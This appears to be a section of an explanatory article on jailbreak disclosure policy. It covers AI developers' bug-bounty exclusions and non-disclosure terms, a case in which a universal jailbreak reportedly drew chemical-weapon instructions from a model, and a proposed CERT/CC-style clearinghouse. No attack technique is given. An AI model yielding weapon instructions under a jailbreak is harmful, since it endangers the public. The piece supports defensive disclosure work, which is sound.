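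### The missing channel for jailbreak reports

Private disclosure works only if someone is willing to accept the report. In August 2026, Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper argued that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

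OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, researchers need the company's consent to disclose even those it has already fixed. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company.

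Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure after the US government's intervention. The subject matter may also justify some of the difference, since repairing a model doesn't recall a weapon recipe that has already spread. Their proposal allows for this by having agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period, and could notify governments and other affected developers at any time.

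They also propose a clearinghouse that would grade reports by a common standard, alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at once, and publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long each company took to fix them. Repair times would be particularly useful to a buyer because, unlike a single test, they show how a system's security holds up as attackers learn.

The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Developers do not have to take part, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that some may prefer not to, because a record of a known jailbreak could help someone sue them.

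The argument rests partly on the authors' own experience, and Gleave's organisation tests safeguards professionally. But anyone can check which programmes exclude jailbreaks, and SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* gives some support to the complaint about informal channels. It describes officials improvising after Fable's release, with worries about its safeguards passing through such channels.

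A harder problem is that the disclosure model used for software assumes a flaw can be fixed before the researcher publishes. Google maintains that repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong remedy. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Each view may be right for different attacks. If a repair blocks only the reported wording, even a general description of the attack could help others find a variant, so the clearinghouse would need to test close variants before letting a researcher publish. If a model's weights are already public, no repair will reach the copies people have downloaded, and delaying publication only gives defenders elsewhere time to prepare.
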